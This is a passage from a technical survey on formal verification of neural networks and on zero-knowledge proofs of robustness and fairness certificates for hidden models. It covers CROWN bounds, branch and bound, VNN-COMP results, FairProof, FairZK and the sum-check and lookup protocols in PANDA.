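Changing the constant from 2.75 to 2.25 lowers the true minimum to 0.25, so A still wins everywhere in the box. But CROWN's bound falls to $-0.25$, so CROWN, which is incomplete, returns "unknown". The bound is lowest at $(0, -1)$, but that point isn't a counterexample because the true margin there is 1.25. The tuned slopes raise the bound only to 0, which rules out a win for B but not a tie.

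Branch and bound resolves such cases by dividing the problem. The certifier picks a neuron whose sign is undecided and considers its two signs separately. In each half ReLU is a straight line at that neuron, so the upper and lower lines coincide and the error there disappears. Splitting on the sign of $z_2$ gives:

- **If $z_2 \ge 0$,** then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) = z_2$ and $g \ge 2.25 + z_1 - z_2 = 2.25 + 2x_2 \ge 0.25$.
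- **If $z_2 \le 0$,** then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) = 0$ and $g \ge 2.25 + z_1 = 2.25 + x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.25$.

Every input falls into one of the halves and both bounds are positive, so A wins throughout the box. If one half had remained undecided, the certifier would have split it again on another neuron. Once it has fixed every neuron's sign, the network is linear in the remaining part of the box, and linear programming can find the exact minimum there. Given enough time, branch and bound either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

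The bound of 1.25 in the second half is lower than necessary because it takes the minimum at $(0, -1)$, where $z_2 = 1$. That point belongs to the other half. A further extension, $\beta$-CROWN, makes use of the sign condition by adding a multiple of it to the bound. Since $z_2 \le 0$, adding $\beta z_2$ with $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the right-hand side, so the inequality

$$g \;\ge\; 2.25 + z_1 + \beta z_2 \;=\; 2.25 + (1+\beta)\,x_1 + (1-\beta)\,x_2$$

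still holds in that half. With $\beta = 1$ the $x_2$ term vanishes, and the minimum over the box rises to 2.25, the true minimum for that half. In a large network, $\beta$-CROWN tunes one such multiplier for each split neuron, together with the slopes. Tighter bounds matter because they settle more subproblems without further splits.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) uses linear constraints to shrink the box. In the example, $z_2 \le 0$ means $x_1 \le x_2$, which restricts both inputs to the range from 0 to 1. On that smaller box, $z_1$ is never negative, and the bound is again 2.25.

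### Why exact answers are hard

With $k$ undecided neurons, branch and bound may have to examine $2^k$ subproblems. Better bounds avoid many of them, but the exact problem remains NP-hard. A fast exact certifier could also be used to solve satisfiability quickly, which is the problem of deciding whether any true-or-false assignment makes a logical formula true.

Let each variable in the formula be an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" fails only when $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$, so on inputs of 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable $x$, the term $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero at 0 and 1 and positive strictly between them. Let A's margin be the sum of all the clause and variable terms. It is zero at an assignment that satisfies every clause and positive at every other point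 in the box. The network is therefore robust, with a strict lead for A, exactly when the formula has no solution.

The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual international competition for certifiers, use a similar construction to catch faulty tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 networks built from formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. The organisers know the right answer for each of these networks in advance, which they do not for most trained networks.

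### How the best certifiers perform

The combined tool $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. It uses tuned slopes and branch and bound on graphics processors, with other solvers for some smaller networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest win, in July 2026. That year's main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solved a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

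| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner solved 94 per cent of the problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, was a close second. PyRAT, in third place, relies on zonotopes. Kaulen and colleagues had already observed that the best tools in the 2025 competition were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

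SuperSimple uses bound propagation without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then $\alpha$-CROWN. It proved about a quarter as many properties as the competition winner. That comparison probably understates what CROWN can do on ordinary problems, since competition problems tend to be hard. The team behind $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN contributed a set of problems on image classifiers and left out every case that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. Still, the gap is wide enough that an owner limited to CROWN would probably miss many certificates that a stronger certifier would find.

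The competition's organisers test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A bug that makes a tool certify properties that don't hold could therefore go unnoticed. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to have to supply a proof with every claim that a property holds.

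## Choosing which kind of certificate to prove

A certificate lets other people check a certifier's answer without trusting the certifier. For a hidden network, this check has to happen inside the zero-knowledge proof, and the network's owner can choose which kind of certificate to prove. This choice largely explains why FairZK can handle networks with 47 million parameters, while FairProof handles networks with about 130.

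The owner can search for any kind of certificate outside the proof, using ordinary software on the plain weights. The proof only has to show that the certificate is valid, which is often much easier than finding it. For example, a computer needs several rounds of calculation to find a square root but only one multiplication to check it. *FairZK* uses this approach for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which it needs for its fairness bound. Finding the eigenvalues of a matrix with $F$ rows takes about $F^3$ steps, while proving that a proposed list is right takes about $F^2$. In tests, this made the proof between 5.7 and 1,045 times faster than a proof of the full computation.

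The search for a certificate does not have to be reliable, so it can run on graphics processors, use rounded arithmetic or rely on guesswork. If a bug makes the certifier accept a false property, as some tools did at VNN-COMP, its certificate will be invalid and the owner will be unable to produce a proof from it.

### What makes a certificate suitable

A certificate should be small, because the owner must commit to every secret number in it as well as to the weights. It should also be quick to check, because any calculation the proof covers takes far longer than the same calculation on plain numbers. With a good certificate, most of the computation therefore happens in the search for it, which the proof doesn't cover.

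A certificate can also leak information if the way to check it depends on secret data. An ordinary program can treat a neuron differently depending on whether its input is positive or negative. The constraints of a zero-knowledge proof are public, so using different constraints for each case would reveal the sign to the checker. The owner can include the constraints for both cases and use a secret bit to select between them, or pad a loop to a fixed number of rounds, but both add work. It is better to find one condition that covers every case, as Zhong and colleagues did for CROWN's straight lines.

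Certificates also differ in what they establish. If a network is not robust, a counterexample is a short proof of that. If every robust network also had a short certificate, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. So every kind of certificate probably has to miss some robust networks, sometimes grow very large, or establish only a weaker conclusion.

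### Enumerating the linear regions

FairProof comes closest to an exact answer. A ReLU network behaves like a single linear function wherever the same neurons are active, so its input space divides into regions with flat sides, one for each pattern of active neurons. The previous section's example, with margin

$$g = 2.75 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

has four regions, which meet along the lines $x_1+x_2=0$ and $x_1=x_2$.

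Yadav and colleagues adapted an algorithm called GeoCert, which explores these regions outwards from the input $x_0$:

1. It starts in the region that contains $x_0$ and computes the distance to each of the region's sides.
2. It takes the nearest side on its list. If the side lies on the boundary between two classes, the algorithm stops and returns the distance.
3. Otherwise it crosses into the neighbouring region, adds that region's sides to the list, and goes back to step 2.

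The result is a radius within which the network's answer cannot change, because the algorithm has already checked every nearer side. To certify fairness, FairProof runs the search once for each combination of values of the sensitive features, such as gender, and reports the smallest radius.

GeoCert finds exact distances by solving an optimization problem for each side, which would take a lot of computation to prove. FairProof instead measures the distance to the infinite plane that contains the side. The distance to a plane $a^\top x = b$ is simply $|b - a^\top x_0|/\|a\|$, but the plane may pass closer to $x_0$ than the side does. In the example, the nearest point on the class boundary is $(1.375,\,-1.375)$, at distance 1.43 from $x_0=(1,0)$. FairProof's method would return 1.24, because the plane $x_1-x_2=2.75$ comes that close at $(1.875,\,-0.875)$, where A still leads by 1. The box with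 $\varepsilon=1$ has its corners at distance 1.41, so only the exact radius covers the box.

Before deployment, the owner commits to the weights and computes a sample point inside every region and on every side. There can be exponentially many regions, but the owner does this work only once. For each query, the owner then proves five things about the search:

- The first region contains $x_0$ and comes from the committed weights.
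- The distances are correct.
- Each new region really borders the one before it, which means that their patterns differ at exactly one neuron.
- The search stopped at a class boundary, where the top scores are equal.
- At every step, the search took the nearest side.

The owner also proves that the reported radius is the smallest one found and that the network's answer is correct. Some of these proofs do not depend on the query, so the owner can prepare them in advance. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two small hidden layers on data about incomes and loans:

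| Data and hidden layers | Sides visited | Proving time per query | Proving time in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 2 and 4 neurons | 13 | 1.2 min | 0.7 min |
| Default Credit, 2 and 4 neurons | 25 | 2.1 min | 1.1 min |
| Adult, 8 and 2 neurons | 38 | 3.9 min | 1.3 min |
| German Credit, 4 and 2 neurons | 40 | 4.9 min | 3.6 min |

Checking took less than five seconds on average, and the average proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. The certificates were also informative, since on the Adult data the average radius was about 20 for a network whose training discouraged overfitting and about 0.5 for one trained without that precaution.

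The proving time grows with the number of sides the search visits, because the owner has to prove every step. FairProof also reveals this number, which depends on the secret weights. For large networks, where the number can become huge, Yadav and colleagues suggest certifying only the final layers. That certificate would cover changes to the values entering those layers, not changes to the input.

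Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this obstacle in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, 2026) shows that simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method in the worst case for several exact questions about ReLU networks. The result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula has a solution takes exponential time.

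### Bound propagation with zonotopes or CROWN

Bound propagation is inexact, but its certificate has a predictable size. For each neuron, a zonotope certificate stores one coefficient for every shared unknown. In the worst case every neuron adds an unknown, so a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons needs about $m^2n^2/2$ coefficients, roughly $m/2$ times the number of weights. CROWN's backward passes produce about twice as many numbers because they compute lower and upper bounds separately. For a network with four layers, either certificate is only a few times larger than the network.

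Checking these certificates saves little computation compared with finding them, since most of the work is matrix multiplication that the proof must cover anyway. The main saving comes from the lines that bound each activation, which the owner can tune for hours without making the proof longer. The proof would only need to show that a tuned ReLU slope lies between 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a possible extension of PANDA, their system for CROWN.

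A zonotope's number of unknowns can leak information about the secret weights, because only neurons whose sign can change add an unknown. The owner can hide this number by reserving an unknown for every neuron and setting its coefficient to zero where the certifier does not need it.

Owners can already prove both kinds of certificate for hidden networks. Outside cryptography, zonotope certifiers have handled networks with more than 88,000 hidden neurons within minutes. Azkaban proves zonotope certificates in zero knowledge. According to Zhong and colleagues, PANDA is faster and produces much smaller proofs, while Azkaban gives a stronger guarantee about rounding. The number of coefficients does not explain PANDA's advantage, which probably comes from how the two systems encode and prove the arithmetic.

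### Refuting a counterexample case by case

Branch and bound can certify many of the inputs that CROWN misses. Its certificate is a tree in which each branching point records the neuron whose sign splits the problem, and each leaf holds a bound for one combination of signs. The checker must confirm that every branching point covers both signs and that every leaf's bound is above zero. The proof can leave out the splits that the certifier tried and abandoned, so checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one.

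The tree can still be large. A CROWN proof takes 226 seconds for PANDA's largest ReLU network, so proving 1,000 leaves separately would take one processor core about 63 hours. The owner could save much of this time by proving the intervals of the hidden neurons once for the whole box and using them in every leaf. Each leaf would then need only the last backward pass. With ten classes and layers of 1,024 neurons, that pass works on a matrix with nine rows instead of 1,024, so it needs less than 1 per cent of the multiplications in a hidden layer's pass. However, the bound in each leaf would be looser, so the tree would need more leaves.

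The size and shape of the tree depend on the weights. To hide the tree's size and shape, the owner can keep the choice of neurons secret and pad the tree to an agreed size by splitting leaves that already have a positive bound. These extra splits keep the certificate valid because a bound that holds in a leaf also holds in both of its halves.

Instead of a CROWN bound, a leaf can hold a list of multipliers that rule out a counterexample. Take the version of the example in which the constant is 2.25, and look at the half where $z_2 = x_1-x_2$ is positive. Write $h$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$, where $z_1=x_1+x_2$. If A failed to win at some point in this half of the box, three inequalities would hold there:

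$$2.25 + h - z_2 \le 0, \qquad z_1 - h \le 0, \qquad -1 - x_2 \le 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities and twice the third gives $0.25 \le 0$, because all the variables cancel after substituting $z_1-z_2 = 2x_2$. This is false, so this half contains no counterexample. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are the whole certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them requires solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

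The parts of a zero-knowledge system for such refutations exist, but apparently no one has built a complete system for hidden networks. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) have worked on generating and checking proofs for neural networks, but Zhong and colleagues point out that such tools reveal information about the model. zkUNSAT proves in zero knowledge that a logical formula has no solution, and zkSMT does the same for formulas that can include arithmetic. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* that these systems keep the proof secret but make the statement public. That does not work here, because the formula to refute contains the network's weights.

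Berrang and colleagues' system for ordinary software supplies much of what is missing. It uses Farkas multipliers to refute sets of linear inequalities whose coefficients are partly secret. On a 32-core machine, it proved 13,746 such refutations together in 68 minutes, but a task with 38,427 ran out of memory. The tested programs were simple models of communication and scheduling with only a few variables. A leaf in a neural network's tree can have thousands of variables, so these timings are weak evidence of how many leaves a proof could cover.

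### Bounds from matrix norms

Another certificate takes much less computation and uses only the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the product of the layers' norms limits how quickly the output can change. In the example, the hidden layer's matrix and the output layer's weights for the margin both have norm $\sqrt2$, so the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit the input moves. The margin is 2.75 at $x_0$, so it stays positive within distance $2.75/2 = 1.375$.

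That is better than FairProof's 1.24, but the method gets worse as networks get deeper. It assumes every layer stretches the change by the maximum amount, but the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. If the method overestimates the change by a factor of two at each of ten layers, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of about 1,000.

*FairZK* uses matrix norms to prove group fairness. It bounds the difference between two groups' average outputs using the weights and two public statistics for each input feature: the difference $\delta$ between the group averages, and the largest distance $\Delta$ of any individual from their group's average. For logistic regression, which amounts to a single neuron with weights $w$ and a sigmoid, the bound is

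$$\tfrac14\,|w\cdot\delta| + \tfrac12\,|w|\cdot\Delta,$$

where $|w|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Deeper networks need a similar calculation at every layer, with spectral norms.

To prove the norm of a matrix $W$, the owner computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $WW^\top$ outside the proof and commits to them. The norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue. A dishonest owner could leave out the largest eigenvalue and list a smaller one twice. To rule this out, the proof also shows that the eigenvectors are orthogonal, up to a small rounding error. The check has the same structure for every matrix of a given size, so it does not branch on secret data. On one core of a laptop, FairZK took 343 seconds to prove its bound for a network with 47 million parameters.

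The bounds are far too loose to guarantee fairness. The difference between the groups cannot exceed 1, but the bounds for nine small test networks ranged from about 10 to 2,022. One network with a measured difference of 0.000 received a bound of 9.95. *FairZK* therefore treats the bound as a score for comparing networks with the same architecture, and in the tests the bound fell as the networks became fairer.

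However, an owner could manipulate such a comparison by dividing the last layer's weights by 1,000. This also divides the score by 1,000, but it leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged if the network answers "yes" whenever its output exceeds one half. A robustness claim of the form $f_t(x)-f_c(x)\le 0$ avoids this problem because rescaling the scores cannot change which is larger.

No published system appears to use matrix norms to prove local robustness for a hidden network, but doing so would let the owner prove the norms only once, because they do not depend on the input $x_0$. Each further input would then need only a proof of the network's scores at that input, which takes a single pass through the network. An owner could also train the network to keep its norms small, as *FairZK* did for some of its test models.

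### Sampled tests and randomized smoothing

Another approach runs the network at random points in the region instead of analysing the region itself. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) proposes such a system, building on FairProof and GeoCert. The system uses verifiable randomness to prevent the owner from choosing convenient points, and proves the network's answers at the points it selects. This proof needs only ordinary passes through the network, which follow the same steps whatever the weights are.

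The conclusion is much weaker. If the network gives the same answer at 300 random points, the calculation used for test inputs gives 95 per cent confidence only that the answer changes in less than 1 per cent of the box's volume. A far smaller region may be enough for an attacker. Suppose the answer changes only when all 784 pixels of an image lie in the upper half of their permitted range. These images fill $2^{-784}$ of the box, or about $10^{-236}$, so random sampling would almost certainly never find one. As with test inputs, the owner must also commit to the weights before anyone draws the points.

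Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it reaches a conclusion about every point in a region. It does so by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network gives the top answer with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$, then the ideal smoothed classifier, with unlimited samples, gives the same answer within Euclidean distance

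$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Suppose the owner names an answer in advance and the network then gives it on all of 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9 per cent confidence, $p$ is at least 0.993, so noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ gives a radius of about 0.62.

The bound does not loosen as the network gets deeper, so smoothing is attractive for large networks. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the owner would also have to answer real queries with that classifier, running the network many times for each one. The proof would have to cover 1,000 passes and show that the noise was random. Proofs of inference and verifiable randomness both exist, but no published system appears to combine them for this purpose.

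### Theorems in a proof assistant and certificates for software

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. TorchLean, by George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean. A Lean proof could establish much more varied claims than a fixed certifier can, and anyone checking the proof would have to trust only Lean's small set of basic rules and the definitions in the theorem. Zhong and colleagues list TorchLean among the tools that reveal information about the model.

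According to Berrang and colleagues, a system called zkPi can prove in zero knowledge that someone has a valid proof written for an interactive theorem prover. Like zkUNSAT, it assumes a public theorem, whereas a theorem about a hidden network's robustness would normally include the weights. The owner could instead try to prove that there *exist* weights that match the commitment and make the network robust. That theorem could be public, because only its proof would contain the weights. But the proof would have to express the calculation of the commitment and all the network's arithmetic in elementary logical steps, which would probably be far too slow for a network of useful size.

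Berrang and colleagues' system proves claims about how secret software behaves over time, for example that a program trying to open a network connection does not wait forever. Its certificate is a ranking function, which assigns a number to each state of the program. The number never increases as the program runs, and it falls whenever the program takes a step that must not recur forever. Since the number cannot fall forever, such steps must eventually stop. Their faster method handled a program with about two million states, taking 25 minutes to prove the claim and three to check the proof, but it requires the program's rules to be linear inequalities over whole numbers. A more general method handled about 4,000 states within two hours.

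Nobody appears to have applied this method to neural networks. An ordinary classifier computes its answer in a fixed number of steps, so it does not need the method. A network that steers a vehicle could need it, but Berrang and colleagues leave systems with continuous quantities, such as speed and position, to future work.

Their method also makes the certificate public, and they warn that a badly chosen certificate could reveal the system. Publishing bound propagation certificates could reveal the first-layer weights, because the interval of a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ has midpoint $w\cdot x_0 + b$. If the owner published these intervals for 785 suitable images of 784 pixels, anyone could solve the resulting equations for every weight in the first layer. A robustness certificate therefore has to stay secret along with the weights.

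### How the choices compare

| Kind of certificate | Secret data besides the weights | Checking compared with finding | Leak from branching | Conclusion | Built for hidden networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | Every region visited | Repeats each step of the search | Number of sides visited | Nearly exact radius | Yes, FairProof |
| Zonotopes | About $m/2$ times the weights | Nearly as much work | Avoidable | Whole region, but misses some robust inputs | Yes, Azkaban |
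| CROWN | About $m$ times the weights | Skips the search for lines | Avoidable | Whole region, but misses some robust inputs | Yes, PANDA |
| Branch and bound | Bounds or multipliers for each leaf | Much less work | Size of the tree, unless padded | Whole region, and can be exact | Parts only |
| Matrix norms | A few matrices per layer | About $F^2$ steps instead of $F^3$ | None | Every input, but very loose | For group fairness, FairZK |
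| Sampled tests | Values from each pass | Same work | None | Most of the region | Proposed by Han |
| Randomized smoothing | Values from each pass | Same work | None | Whole region, for the smoothed classifier | Parts only |
| Proof assistant | The full logical proof | Much less work | Length of the proof, unless padded | Any provable theorem | Parts only |
| Ranking functions | Multipliers; the function itself is public | Less work | Depends on the public function | Behaviour over time | For software only |

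For most owners of networks with up to a few million parameters, CROWN is the best choice at present. It covers the whole region and requires no change to the deployed network. Zonotopes are worth considering if the checker requires a strict treatment of rounding, or if they give tighter bounds for the owner's network.

Enumerating regions suits very small models, such as a credit score based on a few features. It gives each applicant a radius instead of a yes or no for a distance fixed in advance. If an owner needs to certify thousands of inputs and can still retrain the network, retraining it to have small matrix norms could keep the computation for each additional proof low. Smoothing suits networks too large for bound propagation, if the owner can run the network many times for every query.

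Among the kinds of certificate for which nobody has built a zero-knowledge proof, branch and bound is the most promising, because CROWN can leave many inputs uncertified. An owner could prove the easy inputs with CROWN and use branch and bound for the rest, since both establish the same public inequality. But the checker would then see which inputs were hard to certify, unless the owner padded every proof to the same size.

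## Turning bound propagation into a zero-knowledge proof

PANDA, Zhong and colleagues' system for proving CROWN certificates, works in three stages. The owner first runs CROWN on the secret weights in ordinary software, using scaled integers in place of real numbers. Next, the owner commits to the weights, the interval computed for each neuron, the two lines that bound each activation, and every matrix and vector from the backward passes. Finally, the owner proves that these committed values satisfy a fixed list of equations and inequalities that together imply the robustness claim.

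The two-neuron network from the earlier sections is small enough to show all of this. Its hidden layer computes $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$. Class A scores $2.75+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$, class B scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, and the box has half-width 1 around $(1,0)$. With $C=(-1\;\;1)$ and $u=0$, the owner has to prove that B's lead over A never exceeds zero. The numbers are the same as for A's lead, with the signs reversed:

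| Step of the run | Committed values |
|---|---|
| Intervals of $z_1$ and $z_2$ | $[-1,3]$ for both |
| Lines around each ReLU | $z$ below, $0.75z+0.75$ above |
| Start of the last backward pass | $A=(-1,\;1)$, $d=-2.75$ |
| Coefficients split by sign | $A_+=(0,\;1)$, $A_-=(-1,\;0)$ |
| After the activation | $A=(-1,\;0.75)$, $d=-2$ |
| After the linear layer | $A=(-0.25,\;-1.75)$, $d=-2$ |
| Upper limit on B's lead | $U=-0.25$ |

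The proof has to connect each row to the ones before it. Three cryptographic tools do this: one for matrix products, one for reading values out of commitments, and one for looking values up in tables.

### Checking a matrix product at one random point

In the linear-layer step, the owner multiplies $(-1,\;0.75)$ by the hidden layer's weights. With a scale of 4, the claim is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-4 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1 & -7\end{pmatrix}.$$

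The owner could write every multiplication as a separate constraint. That takes four constraints here, but over a billion to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), treating matrix products as generic circuits adds at least a large constant-factor overhead. PANDA instead applies the sum-check protocol to the whole product at once, using a method from *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013).

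The method first turns each matrix into a polynomial. The row $(-1,\;-7)$ becomes $-1-6y$, which equals $-1$ at $y=0$ and $-7$ at $y=1$ but also has a value at every other $y$. Similarly, $(-4,\;3)$ becomes $-4+7x$. A larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of its row and column numbers, so 1,024 columns take ten variables. Only one polynomial with degree at most one in each variable matches the matrix's entries. It is called the multilinear extension and is written with a tilde.

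If $P=AW$, the extensions satisfy

$$\widetilde P(r,s)=\sum_{k}\widetilde A(r,k)\,\widetilde W(k,s)$$

for all $r$ and $s$, where $k$ runs over the ordinary column numbers of $A$ in binary. Both sides have degree at most one in each variable and agree on the entries of the matrix, so they are the same polynomial. The checker can therefore test the whole product at a single random point. In the example, the test goes as follows:

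1. The checker picks a random column position, say 5. The claimed product has the value $-1-6\cdot 5=-31$ there. The weight matrix at column position 5 becomes $1-10x$.
2. The owner sends the polynomial $g(x)=(-4+7x)(1-10x)=-4+47x-70x^2$. The checker confirms that $g(0)+g(1)=-4-27=-31$.
3. The checker picks another random number, say 3, and computes $g(3)=-493$. It remains to confirm that the two matrices have the values 17 and $-29$ at this point, since $17\cdot(-29)=-493$.

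Suppose the owner had claimed the product was $(-1,\;-8)$. Its value at position 5 would be $-36$, so the owner would have to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to $-36$. That polynomial would match the true one at no more than two points, so it would almost certainly fail in the last step. The random numbers here are small for readability, but PANDA draws them from a field with about $2^{254}$ elements. For matrices of 1,024 rows and columns, a false product passes with probability at most about 40 in $2^{254}$.

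With more variables, the last two steps repeat. In each round, the owner sends a polynomial in one variable, the checker compares it with the previous one, and a random number replaces that variable. The protocol reduces a sum over $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026), so a sum over 1,024 columns takes ten rounds.

Fixing $r$ and $s$ at the start reduces the work by collapsing $A$ into a single row and $W$ into a single column, and only these two vectors enter the sum. According to *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the outputs of language models, the owner's work to prove the product of an $m\times k$ matrix and a $k\times n$ matrix is proportional to $mk+kn$, while the multiplication takes $mkn$ steps. The owner must still multiply the matrices, but can use ordinary software and any algorithm. For two matrices of 1,024 rows and columns, Thaler measured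 2.17 seconds for the multiplication and 0.03 seconds more for the proof. In that experiment the checker held both matrices, so the owner did not have to commit to them.

PANDA's largest networks have 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. CROWN's matrix products for such a network require about 5.4 billion multiplications, while the sum-checks require fewer than 20 million, not counting the work on the commitments.

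### Reading one value from a committed matrix

The test ends with three values, $-31$, 17 and $-29$, which belong to matrices that the checker cannot see. The owner has to prove that these values match the commitments. PANDA does this with Hyrax, a commitment scheme from *Doubly-efficient zkSNARKs without trusted setup* (Wahby, Tzialla and colleagues, 2018).

Hyrax commits to a matrix row by row. For a row $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, the commitment is

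$$\mathrm{Com}(x)=g_1^{x_1}\,g_2^{x_2}\cdots g_n^{x_n}\,h^{s},$$

where $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and $h$ are public elements of a group and $s$ is a secret random number. The result is one group element, however long the row is. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns therefore needs 1,024 commitments instead of a million. These commitments can also be added without opening them, because the product of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of the two rows.

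Evaluating the extension of a matrix at a point means taking a weighted sum of its rows and then a weighted sum of the result's entries. At row position 3 and column position 5, the weights are $(1-3,\;3)=(-2,\;3)$ for the rows and $(1-5,\;5)=(-4,\;5)$ for the columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-2 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -5\end{pmatrix},\qquad 1\cdot(-4)+(-5)\cdot 5=-29.$$

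The checker can do the first half alone by raising the two row commitments to the powers $-2$ and 3 and multiplying the results, which gives a commitment to $(1,\;-5)$ without revealing that row. The owner then proves in zero knowledge that the committed row, combined with the public weights $(-4,\;5)$, gives the stated value. In the full protocol, the owner also hides that value and the sum-check polynomials in commitments, but PANDA's prototype omits this protection.

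Under the discrete logarithm assumption, the commitment is binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a second row with the same commitment. It hides the row even without this assumption, because the random $s$ makes every row equally consistent with what the checker sees. Someone who could compute discrete logarithms, for example with a large quantum computer, could forge new proofs but could not extract the weights from old commitments.

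Hyrax also needs no trusted setup. In some other schemes, someone has to generate secret random numbers and then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Two rival states would struggle to agree on who should do that. Wahby and colleagues generate the public group elements with a hash function, so both sides can recompute them.

### Looking values up in a table

For activations and inequalities, the owner proves that secret values appear in a public table. PANDA does this with LogUp-GKR, a lookup argument from *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023).

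Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the owner's secret values are 2, 0 and 2. The owner commits to the number of times each table entry occurs, which is 1, 0, 2 and 0. The claim then becomes an equation between sums of fractions:

$$\frac{1}{X-2}+\frac{1}{X-0}+\frac{1}{X-2}=\frac{1}{X-0}+\frac{0}{X-1}+\frac{2}{X-2}+\frac{0}{X-3}.$$

If one of the secret values were 5, the left side would contain $\frac{1}{X-5}$, and no choice of counts on the right could cancel it. The checker tests the equation at one random $X$. The owner must commit to the counts before learning $X$, because it is easy to find false counts that work for a single known value. The number of lookups must also be smaller than the field's characteristic $p$, because $p$ copies of the same fraction add up to zero. PANDA's field is large enough that this is no restriction.

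Division is awkward to prove, so the owner adds the fractions in pairs without dividing, by the schoolbook rule

$$\frac{a_0}{b_0}+\frac{a_1}{b_1}=\frac{a_0b_1+a_1b_0}{b_0b_1}.$$

The results form a tree with the total at the top. A sum-check at each level reduces a claim about that level to a claim about the one below, until the only claims left are about the secret values, the table and the counts. This method is the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

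In an earlier version of LogUp, the owner also had to commit to every fraction. Committing to one number with a scheme like Hyrax's takes as much computation as several hundred multiplications, while the tree takes about 43 multiplications and 29 additions per lookup. From these counts, Papini and Haböck expected the owner's work to fall at least tenfold. But they call their text an informal note and leave the formal security analysis to another document, which a suspicious checker should ask for before relying on the lookups.

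### What each constraint prevents

The constraints follow CROWN's steps, and if any constraint were missing, a dishonest owner could exploit the gap. Suppose such an owner has the same two-neuron network with 1.75 in place of 2.75. B now beats A by 2 to 1.75 at $(1,-1)$, so the network is not robust in the box. An honest run of CROWN gives an upper limit of 0.75 on B's lead. To pass the check, the owner needs to bring this limit down to zero or below.

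**The starting values** tie each backward pass to the committed weights. For a hidden layer $k$ the pass must start from $A=W^{(k)}$ and $d=b^{(k)}$, and for the last layer $m$ from

$$A=C\,W^{(m)},\qquad d=C\,b^{(m)}.$$

Without this constraint, the owner could start from $d=-2.75$ instead of $-1.75$ and reach $-0.25$. Every later step would be correct, but the resulting bound would apply to a different network.

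**Sign splitting** separates $A$ into $A_+=\max(A,0)$ and $A_-=\min(A,0)$ to determine which line CROWN uses for each neuron. For an upper limit, CROWN multiplies positive coefficients by the upper line and negative ones by the lower line. If the owner could put the coefficient $-1$ of the first ReLU into $A_+$, the proof would subtract the upper line instead of the lower one, and the limit would again fall to $-0.25$. PANDA proves the split with lookups in a table of pairs $(x,\max(0,x))$, once for $A$ and once for $-A$. A $1{,}024\times1{,}024$ matrix therefore needs about two million lookups. The lookups for $-A$ seem avoidable, since the proof could check the equation $A_-=A-A_+$ instead.

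**The relaxation update** replaces each activation by its line:

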